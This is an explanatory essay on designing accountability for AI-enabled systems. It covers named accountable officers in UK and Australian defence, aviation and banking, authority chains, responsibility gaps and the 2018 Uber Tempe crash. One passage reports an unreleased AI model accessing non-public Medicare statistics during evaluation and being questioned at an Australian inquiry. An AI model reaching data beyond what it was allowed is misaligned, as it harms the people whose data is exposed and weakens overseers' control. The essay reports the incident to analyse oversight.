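# Designing accountability for AI-enabled systems: named individuals, authority, operating bounds and configuration control

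## What accountability requires, and who controls an AI-enabled system

Accountability is the duty of one party to explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An AI-enabled system is a machine or service in which a trained model shapes what happens, such as a program that flags tumours on scans, a trading algorithm or a car that steers itself. The system includes the software, sensors, data and operators around the model. Some of these systems are autonomous, meaning that once a person has started them, they select and carry out some actions without a new human decision for each. Several organisations usually help build and run such a system. When it causes harm, the person whom the rules hold accountable may not have known what it was doing and may have had no way to change it.

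### The accountability relation

Much of the writing on AI accountability starts from a definition that Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

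Under this definition, a company that publishes a long safety report has been transparent but has not yet accounted to anyone, because nobody has to read the report or ask about it. For Bovens, consequences must be possible but need not follow every time. He avoids the word "sanction" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective at getting a wrong put right.

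The definition leaves the standard of judgement implicit. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots), lists it as a separate element, alongside the actor, the forum, the process and the implications. The standard should be listed separately because one actor often faces several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a court asks whether conduct was lawful, while a professional body asks whether it was competent.

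A recent hearing in Australia had most of these parts: an actor, a forum, an explanation, a judgement and some prospect of consequences. In June 2026 an unreleased model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system, while the company was evaluating it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney and said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts first. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*,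 and the government was considering a mandatory reporting regime and whether the breach was illegal.

The accountability relation was weak in two ways. First, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear, so the committee did not get to choose who answered. Second, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. A forum can make little use of its power to question an actor if it depends on that actor to learn that there is anything to ask about.

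In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi describe the preconditions for accountability more abstractly, as recognised authority, questioning and limits on power. The actor has to accept that the forum is entitled to an account, the forum has to be able to question the actor, and the arrangement has to restrict what the actor may do. Limits on power also appear in Lindberg's work on political accountability, which *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises. For Lindberg, accountability follows a transfer of decision-making power, and the party that handed over the power can demand a justification and, if necessary, take the power back. For an AI-enabled system, that would mean withdrawing permission to run it, which may matter more to the next person at risk than a fine would.

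### Accountability and its neighbours

People often use "accountable", "responsible", "liable" and "to blame" interchangeably. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves criticism for what they did, given what they knew and could control. Blame is the criticism itself, and it can be directed at the wrong person. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Oversight means watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

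Suppose a hospital uses a program to sort chest scans by urgency. The program puts a scan showing a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue, and the patient dies. An engineer at the supplier knew that the program did badly on images from older scanners but left this out of the manual, so she bears moral responsibility. A court orders the hospital to pay, so the hospital is liable. The newspapers blame the radiologist who was on shift. Oversight was the job of a safety committee, which was supposed to review the program's errors every month but had stopped meeting. The medical director is accountable because he has to explain all of this to the health regulator, even if he did nothing wrong himself.

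That last possibility is a normal feature of accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, observe that institutions often designate people to answer because those people have money, rank or the ability to give an explanation, whether or not they caused the harm. They also think the moral and institutional ideas of accountability should overlap, so that someone whose faulty action caused harm is almost always among those who answer, and someone who suffered it almost always has a place in the forum. Definitions of accountability differ, however. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), for instance, treats liability as a part of it.

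These ideas also differ in timing. Duties to test the system, keep records and have someone on watch exist before anything has gone wrong. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterwards, when a forum examines what the actor did. He counts it as one form of control among several, since orders, budgets and laws also steer conduct without requiring anyone to justify themselves. An official who expects hard questions later will probably take more care, and the questions usually concern duties that existed beforehand. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the law does not hold people absolutely responsible when a machine fails or a human agent misbehaves. Their responsibility depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took.

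A named accountable person combines the two, because an organisation designates the person in advance for a judgement that comes later. The designation alone is not a precaution, since writing a name on a form does not make a program sort scans any better unless that person then does something.

### From developer to maintainer

Whether that person can act depends on their position in the chain of parties around the system. Reed and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the developer, who trains the model, through one or more deployers, who adapt it to a purpose, to the user and then the recipient, who experiences the system's effects without having had any part in it. (The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the user, so "integrator" is a less ambiguous word for the party in the middle.) In a large organisation, the user is several people, because those who buy, approve, operate and maintain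 a system are rarely the same.

The **model developer** knows how the model performed in tests and where it is known to fail, but not how other people will use it. The developer can change the model itself and often continues to do so after release. It leaves a forum mostly documents, such as evaluation reports and a model card, which briefly describes the model's purpose and limits.

The **integrator** turns the model into a product by adding data sources, instructions, an interface and safeguards. Reed and colleagues note that integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. An integrator that builds on another company's closed model can change nearly everything around the model's weights (the numbers set during training), but not the weights themselves. Even small settings can have large effects.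 Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that checks a model's answer to a clinical query against a set of guidelines. If the guidelines support three of the four claims in the answer, it scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.85 would send the answer to human review, while a threshold of 0.70 would let it pass without review. The integrator's staff choose the threshold, and the reviewers want their reasons recorded.

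The **buyer** knows its own work best, including which patients come in, which scanners are old and how busy the night shift is. It can change the contract, the staffing and the workflow, or decide not to use the product. But it may know very little about the product's faults. Reed and colleagues give three reasons: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; suppliers may not know that they have created a risk; and some risks come from interactions between components, so they appear only once the system is in use.

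The **approving official** has formal authority, meaning permission to commit the organisation. This does not by itself give the official knowledge of the system or the practical ability to alter it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how that knowledge can be lost. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Without anyone making an obvious mistake, the warning that the result held only under certain conditions may have been lost along the way. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". He argues that length is not the cause, since a one-page summary can keep the crucial caveat and a long report can bury it. His article is a theory with no data of its own, so how often this happens remains an open question. The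 official can refuse, or approve with conditions, but can base that decision only on the information they received.

The **operator** sees the individual case and the system's output, and can often override it. Writers on autonomous systems describe the operator's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which the system senses, selects and acts. A human is *in* the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves, *on* the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, and *out of* the loop if nobody is in a position to intervene in time. The radiologist in the hospital example is on the loop at best. The program orders the queue, but she can open a scan out of turn if something makes her suspicious. These labels describe only the formal arrangement. Reed and colleagues warn of a clear risk that people who formally make the final decision will come to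 rubber-stamp the system's recommendations.

The **maintainer** installs updates, replaces parts and adjusts settings. The maintainer knows what changed and when, but may not know which test results the official relied on to approve the earlier version. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that developers update weights, safety layers and built-in instructions after release, while the organisations that run these systems alter the data sources and prompts. The system that a regulator inspected may therefore have changed by the following week. A technician with no formal standing in the approval can have more practical authority over the system than the official who signed for it.

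Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture of the system or controls the chain from end to end. This affects citizens when a public body uses software whose designer had other goals. If citizens can question the administrator but not the designer, they get answers only in form, not in substance, according to *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021).

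### The problem of many hands

When many people each contribute a part, it is difficult to hold anyone to account. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes it in government, where many people handle a decision and those who shaped it have often moved on before anyone can see that it was a bad one. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996 and returned to it in a later paper with Cooper and colleagues. She found many hands at four levels: companies in which no one person is responsible for every development decision, groups of engineers who build separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault.

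Machine learning adds to this by dividing the work among several groups. One group frames the problem and selects the data, another picks the type of model, another trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best, and another monitors it in use. A product may also start from a ready-made model built by many people. Dividing the work also gives people an excuse to avoid responsibility. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that firms tend to take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Sometimes nobody had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

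Cooper and colleagues nonetheless think tracing a harm back through the chain is a solvable technical problem. That seems right where the records exist, though the work can be enormous even inside one company. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents in which its models did things their users did not intend. Even a full reconstruction of what a system did does not settle who should answer for it.

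Bovens sets out four ways a forum can decide whom to hold to account. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which spares it the search for individuals. It can call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below and questions them in turn. It can treat any member as answerable for the whole, which he thinks is fair only in special circumstances, such as small bodies that decide together. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. He finds this last approach the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to know the most about who did what.

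The common rule for AI-enabled systems follows the second of these, with a person who need not be at the very top. Naming an accountable person designates one individual in advance to answer for the system, or for the process that governs it. Three other designs can support that rule or replace it:

- An authority map records which people, organisations and components can make the system act, change it or stop it, alone or together.
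- Operating bounds state the place, time, task and environment in which the system may act, and what it must do on leaving them.
- Configuration control governs changes to the exact set of software, model weights, settings, permissions, data sources and hardware that the organisation tested and approved, and includes a check that the version in use still matches it.

The same questions apply to all four designs. Did the accountable party have the information at the time, and could it have acted on it? Is there a record that a forum can examine without relying on the actor's word? Does the design make the harm less likely, as well as determining who must explain it?

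## Naming one accountable person

Governments made named individuals accountable for aircraft and banks before they did so for AI, and the older rules tend to give the named person clearer powers.

### The case for a single name

When the hospital's program did badly on images from older scanners, an engineer, a purchasing manager and two radiologists might each have suspected the problem and assumed somebody else was dealing with it. Once the hospital has made the medical director answerable for the program, he can't assume that. He can ask colleagues for help, but he remains responsible for the problem, and his colleagues know to bring their doubts to him.

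The director also has more reason than the supplier or the department to read the program's test results, and to refuse the program if they are poor, because he will have to explain the approval if a patient dies. The supplier wants a sale and the department wants a shorter queue, so both gain from a quick approval.

Psychological research gives this argument some conditional support. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews experiments on people who expected to have to justify their judgements. People are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed its own views. People who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending their decision. An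 organisation should therefore name the accountable person before it chooses a system, because someone who inherits a finished decision may justify it rather than examine it.

Naming one person also helps outsiders, because a bereaved family or a regulator can question that person without first working out which of several companies and departments did what. Naming the person in advance makes it harder for the organisation to pick someone junior to blame afterwards.

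### Frimpong's proposal

In *Artificial Intelligence on Trial*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Frimpong (2025) proposes that every organisation using AI name an "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner", a person or role with final accountability for a system's outcomes. The owner need not have built the system but would need formal authority to approve and oversee it. The organisation could not deploy the system until it had named an owner.

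Frimpong's main argument is that the people who understand an AI system's risks are usually not the people with the authority to act on them. A data scientist may find bias in the training data, but only an executive or product owner can authorise the expensive retraining that would remove it. The executive may approve the system without understanding the risk. Frimpong proposes solving this problem by adding duties to an existing senior job. At a trading firm, the chief investment officer would approve a risk assessment for each algorithm and could halt any algorithm that behaved unexpectedly. At a company that uses software to screen job applicants, the head of human resources would sign off fairness reports and then monitor who was hired. Both would report to a board committee and the chief executive.

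When a supplier and a customer share control, each would name an owner. The two owners would agree in advance who documents the training data and the model's known limits, and one of them, the primary owner, would give final approval. If harm occurred, the supplier's owner would deal with faults in the model, and the customer's owner would deal with faults in the customer's setup or use of it. If both kinds of fault were involved, the primary owner would call a joint meeting.

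This division only works after somebody has established the cause, and each owner would prefer the cause to lie with the other. The customer may also be unable to inspect the model to verify the supplier's account.

In Frimpong's medical example, a hospital's chief medical officer reviews and approves every treatment plan that an AI system generates, checking it against clinical guidelines and the patient's data. One person could not do this carefully in a large cancer hospital. The officer would probably end up signing every plan without careful review, which is the rubber-stamping that Reed and colleagues warn about.

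Frimpong also acknowledges that senior executives may refuse the role because they fear lawsuits or damage to their reputations, and that technical staff may accept it but lack the authority to make it effective. He suggests that regulators clarify how far an owner's liability extends and protect organisations that have made good-faith efforts.

The paper gives a plausible account of why organisations fail to act on what their staff know, but no evidence that naming an owner would fix the problem. So far he has only applied the idea to three past failures, using public documents. He proposes to test it with a survey of executives at about a hundred firms and a year-long study inside a hospital.

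### A process, a system or an outcome

A rule that names a person also has to specify what that person answers for. In the hospital, someone named for a *process* would answer for whether the hospital tests, approves and monitors its AI programs properly, and might never have heard of the program that sorts chest scans. Someone named for a *system* would answer for that program, including whether it suited the hospital's scanners when it arrived and whether it still does. Someone named for each *outcome* would answer for every scan the program sorts, including the one that showed a collapsed lung.

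Holding the named person accountable for outcomes helps victims most, because that person cannot excuse a failure by saying the procedure was sound. But someone who did everything right may then have to answer for a failure that no reasonable test would have caught. This is acceptable if answering means explaining what happened and putting it right, but much harder to defend if it means losing a job or paying a fine. A person accountable only for a process can carry out every duty and still let a bad system through.

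Existing rules differ in what they make a named person accountable for. The UK's Ministry of Defence makes its senior AI officers accountable for a process, while Australia's defence department wants a named official to be accountable for every outcome. British military aviation names officers to answer for the aircraft they operate, and the EU's AI Act assigns people to oversee particular systems. Airline executives and senior bankers answer for an area of business, but regulators judge the bankers by their conduct and not simply by the result.

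### Responsible AI Senior Officers in UK defence

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires each main budget-holding part of the ministry, such as the Army, the Royal Navy or the Royal Air Force, to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The RAISO must make sure that every AI project in the organisation has proper assurance, meaning evidence that people can rely on the system and that its use is ethical. The RAISO must also create any other roles this requires and define the competence each one needs.

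When a system moves from development into operational use, the sending organisation's RAISO must check that the receiving organisation has working accountability arrangements, and the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the system. RAISOs must also confirm, through their delegates, that AI from other countries meets British policy. Each organisation's executive board sends an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

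The ministry does not expect the RAISO to answer for everything. Under the directive, the operator and the officer who holds the safety duty are not solely responsible for an AI-enabled system's behaviour. Other people must be responsible for the factors that contributed to it, such as the correctness of the training data. The directive also requires a statement, for every agreed context of use, of who is ultimately accountable for using the system, and that person need not be the RAISO.

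Approval follows a separate route, which depends on an ethical risk rating:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |

The rating combines the likelihood and impact of harm, and it measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is reasonable when a safeguard is well tested, but an overconfident assessment can also lower the rating and send the decision to someone more junior. People who know the system are best placed to notice such overconfidence, but some of them may want the system approved.

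If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the directive requires the organisation to halt development or use until it can manage the risk. However, the passage on halting does not specify who gives the order, and the power to order a halt is the one that would matter most to a named person.

The UK Ministry of Defence's language has moved away from personal accountability. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that organisations were then filling the post of "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", which appears to be an earlier title for the same post.

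A year after publishing the directive, the UK Ministry of Defence reported in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) that 17 defence organisations had named a RAISO, ranging from the Army to Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steelmaker. It said that more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and that most had a good understanding of where they were using AI. A minority were not yet using it. The ministry described the work as at "a formative stage", and every RAISO said the biggest challenge was finding enough qualified and experienced people. In some organisations, technical experts supported the RAISO alongside their main jobs.

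According to the report, RAISOs are not responsible for technical delivery or for assuring or deploying individual systems. They "do not own all organisational levers", and the ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". A RAISO can therefore explain why the Army tests AI systems as it does, but may be unable to explain why a particular system failed, so someone else in the project has to do that.

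The report is based on the organisations' own statements. It contains no example of a RAISO refusing, delaying or withdrawing a system, and no count of such cases. They may have occurred, and defence organisations have reasons not to publish them. The public record shows that the ministry filled the posts and started the training, but not whether any system turned out differently as a result.

The role also differs between organisations. At the SSRO, the small public body that regulates the pricing of defence contracts awarded without competition, the RAISO gives expert guidance and keeps staff use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, under review. The Army's RAISO has a far larger portfolio. Suppliers do not have to appoint a RAISO, according to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the ministry's 2026 handbook for AI practitioners. Many have someone in a similar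 role, but the requirement does not apply to the companies that may know the most about the model.

PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. The ministry's ethics advisers met in December 2025 to discuss a refresh of the policy, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a suggestion that new case studies show who makes decisions besides the RAISOs. This implies that the published account of these senior officers leaves readers unsure who decides.

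### Australia's Accountable Officers

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, aims to preserve "individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes". An identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, answers for what an AI-enabled function does and for the resulting decisions and outcomes. Nobody can transfer that accountability to the technology.

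The Accountable Officer changes as the system moves through its life. One official might answer for it while the department is buying it, and another once it enters service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer has to document the system's risks, limitations and controls and communicate them to the successor. This includes how people are supposed to control the system and where that control may fall short. The department also requires a record of the transfer, so an investigator can establish who held the post on a given day.

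An Accountable Officer can delegate authority and tasks down the chain of command, with a record of the delegation, but remains accountable. Everyone else, including officials who have since moved to other jobs, remains accountable for their own contribution. In Bovens's terms, the policy combines two approaches by making one person answer for the whole and each contributor answer for a part.

Suppose a surveillance system misidentifies a fishing boat because the team that bought the system accepted poor training data four years earlier. The current officer has to explain and correct the mistake, while the earlier officials have to account for the data. The British RAISO, by contrast, would have to show that the organisation had a sound procedure for checking data.

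The Australian policy is less specific about the officer's powers. The officer must monitor unintended bias and harm, choose a suitable form of human control and make sure users are trained. The policy does not expressly give the officer a budget or the power to withdraw a system. It cites capability managers, who run major equipment programmes, as examples of Accountable Officers, and they probably have much of this authority through their existing posts. Whether every officer has it depends on whom the department appoints.

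### Older posts with powers attached

British military aviation began making named individuals accountable after a fatal accident. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). A few years before the crash, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and a Ministry of Defence project team managed the work. Haddon-Cave called the exercise "a lamentable job from start to finish". It should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near very hot pipes.

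Many people were responsible for the Nimrod on paper. The project team had handed management of the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long service record. Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals by name. His review is good evidence that responsibility diffuses in a large organisation and that job titles alone do not prevent this.

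The ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. It also created a chain of duty holders, officers who are personally and legally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. The chain usually runs from the commander of a station or force, through a more senior operating commander, to the head of the service. Each duty holder has to keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who cannot do this has to refer the risk up the chain or stop the flying. The organisations that maintain the aircraft and vouch for its design have to support the duty holder with information and advice.

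A duty holder has a defined set of aircraft, a standard those aircraft must meet, and an order to give if they fail to meet it. The RAISO has a wider remit but cannot give an equivalent order. The duty holder depends on engineers for technical knowledge and may not control the money for a repair, which is one reason the chain continues to the top of the service.

Under a US federal aviation rule, 14 CFR 5.25, an airline must identify an "accountable executive" who has final authority over its operations and ultimate responsibility for their safety. The executive must also control the money and staff that those operations need, and so cannot say that somebody else refused to pay for safety. In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration extended these requirements to charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers.

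An executive with that much control of a large airline will rarely see the work in the hangar, so the rule requires the airline to appoint managers who look for hazards, monitor whether safety measures work and report regularly to the executive. The executive must review the airline's safety performance and order corrections. The airline must also run a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. These requirements do not guarantee that bad news reaches the executive.

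British financial regulation shows how a forum can judge a named person fairly. In 2013, after the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the senior managers regime, which followed in 2016, banks give the regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule in an area the manager runs, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it has to show that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

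A 2023 case against Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, shows how this works for technology. In 2018 TSB moved its customer records to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Abarca £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, and that he had accepted the supplier's assurances of readiness without enough challenge. The fine was for these failings in his own oversight, not simply for the system's failure. A manager who buys an AI model from another company could be in the same position.

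It is less clear how many questions are enough for AI. Reasonable steps are fairly familiar for a computer migration, which either works on the day or does not, but less so for a model that approves loans well on average and badly for a group of customers nobody thought to check. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked it to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on an AI system.

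Similar posts exist elsewhere, such as the nominated manager in Britain's self-driving law. But a signature can be a formality, as the chief executive's certification was at Knight Capital, an American trading firm.

### Human overseers under the EU's AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit and policing. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and interrupt them.

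The organisation must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and notify the supplier and the authorities. These legal duties all fall on the organisation, not on the overseer, who can intervene but does not answer to a regulator. A RAISO is accountable for a process but may have little means to intervene in a particular system. An organisation could therefore fill both kinds of post and still have nobody who can stop a system and is also required to explain it.

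These duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

### When a post is more than a name

In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue that control and accountability should be aligned, because control enables people to avoid bad outcomes from AI and accountability motivates them to do so. For a named person, this alignment depends on four practical matters.

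The person needs to receive **information** without having to ask for it. This should include failures, changes to the system and the conditions attached to its test results, which Hill thinks summaries tend to lose. They need the **power to stop** the system themselves, and staff who will carry out that order even on a night shift. They also need a **budget**, because someone who can stop a system but cannot pay to repair it has to choose between losing it and tolerating the fault, usually under pressure to tolerate it.

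The accountable person also needs **protection when they refuse**. A refusal immediately annoys colleagues and delays a project, but nobody sees the harm it prevents. Frimpong suggests keeping the accountable role separate from performance evaluation. A fixed term or direct access to the board would also help.

The rules for the posts above provide these to very different degrees:

| Post | Information | Power to stop | Budget | Protection for refusing |
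|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISO, UK defence | Owners of medium- and high-risk projects must report to the officer | Not spelled out | Not spelled out; experts are scarce | Not spelled out |
| Accountable Officer, Australian defence | Previous officer must hand over risks and limits | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
| Duty holder, UK military aviation | Supporting organisations must advise | Yes | Partial; can refer the risk upward | Partial; the safety standard justifies a refusal |
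| Accountable executive, US airlines | Safety managers must report regularly | Yes | Yes, with control of staff | For employees who report hazards |
| Senior manager, UK banks | The manager must seek it out | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Partial; reasonable steps are enough |
| Human overseer, EU AI Act | Training and the supplier's instructions | Yes | "Necessary support" | Not spelled out |

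A person whose power is "not spelled out" may still have it through their rank, as a general or a capability manager might. To find out, a regulator or a parliamentary committee can ask to see the last warning the person received about the system, which system they last stopped, and how much they spent on fixing one. It can also ask what happened to the last person in the post who refused to approve something.

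## When the named person lacks information or control

The published rules for Britain's RAISOs and Australia's Accountable Officers do not expressly give them the power to stop an AI system. Their ministries could add that power, but some critics of the single-name rule doubt that this would be enough. They argue that nobody could have as much knowledge and control of a complex autonomous system as such a post demands.

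### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair and useful to hold people accountable only for what they could know about and influence.
2. In a complex autonomous system, several organisations share the knowledge and control, and each has its part at a different time.
3. One person therefore often has too little of either.
4. Naming that person then puts the blame in the wrong place or changes nothing.

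The first step contains two claims, one about fairness and one about usefulness. Suppose the hospital's program puts an urgent scan at the bottom of a queue of 300, and the radiologist has no reason to open it early. Disciplining her would be unfair because she did nothing wrong, and useless because any replacement would work through the queue in the same order.

A person can have either information or control without the other. The supplier's engineer knew about the problem with older scanners but could not withdraw the program from the hospital. The medical director had that authority but did not know about the problem.

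The third step is qualified by "often", so the argument does not apply to every system. A clinic that builds, tests and runs its own program on its own scans may well have one person who knows enough and can act.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave an early version of the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The manufacturer of an ordinary machine is responsible if it does not work as specified, and the operator is responsible for how they use it. Matthias thought this division fails for machines that learn from experience, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such machines will do. He thought society would have to give them up or accept some harms for which it could not fairly hold anyone responsible.

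Most AI systems today learn from a fixed set of data and do not keep learning once in use, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Developers can therefore test the version people will use, but they still cannot predict every output. A hospital might know that its program misplaces one urgent scan in fifty without knowing which ones. This responsibility gap is smaller than the one Matthias described, because somebody chose to use the program despite that error rate and can explain why.

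Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considered three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose whom it attacked. The weapon itself cannot suffer punishment in a way that would satisfy the victims. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

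Matthias and Sparrow worried that there would be nobody to blame, whereas the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people would blame someone too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The international lawyer Marta Bo, in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), cites Elish's observation that people continued to blame pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the work of flying.

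After an accident, the engineers and executives who shaped the system may escape blame because each contributed only a little, while the person closest to the system is held responsible.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

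The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
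| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
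| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez takes over | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early but took more than four seconds to identify the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operator training covered that hazard.

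Uber had also limited what the software could do in an emergency. If preventing a collision required very hard or sudden braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and expected the operator to step in if the danger was real. But the software did not alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

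Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations after the crash, a car with Volvo's system switched on avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, but when a British research centre reproduced the crash on a test track with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

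About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as its safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

Vasquez could still have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her phone for the whole trip. Her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another one, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber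 pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). On the NTSB's figures, an operator who was watching the road would not have needed to respond instantly, though *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a legal commentary, asks whether it is reasonable to expect that of anyone in such a situation.

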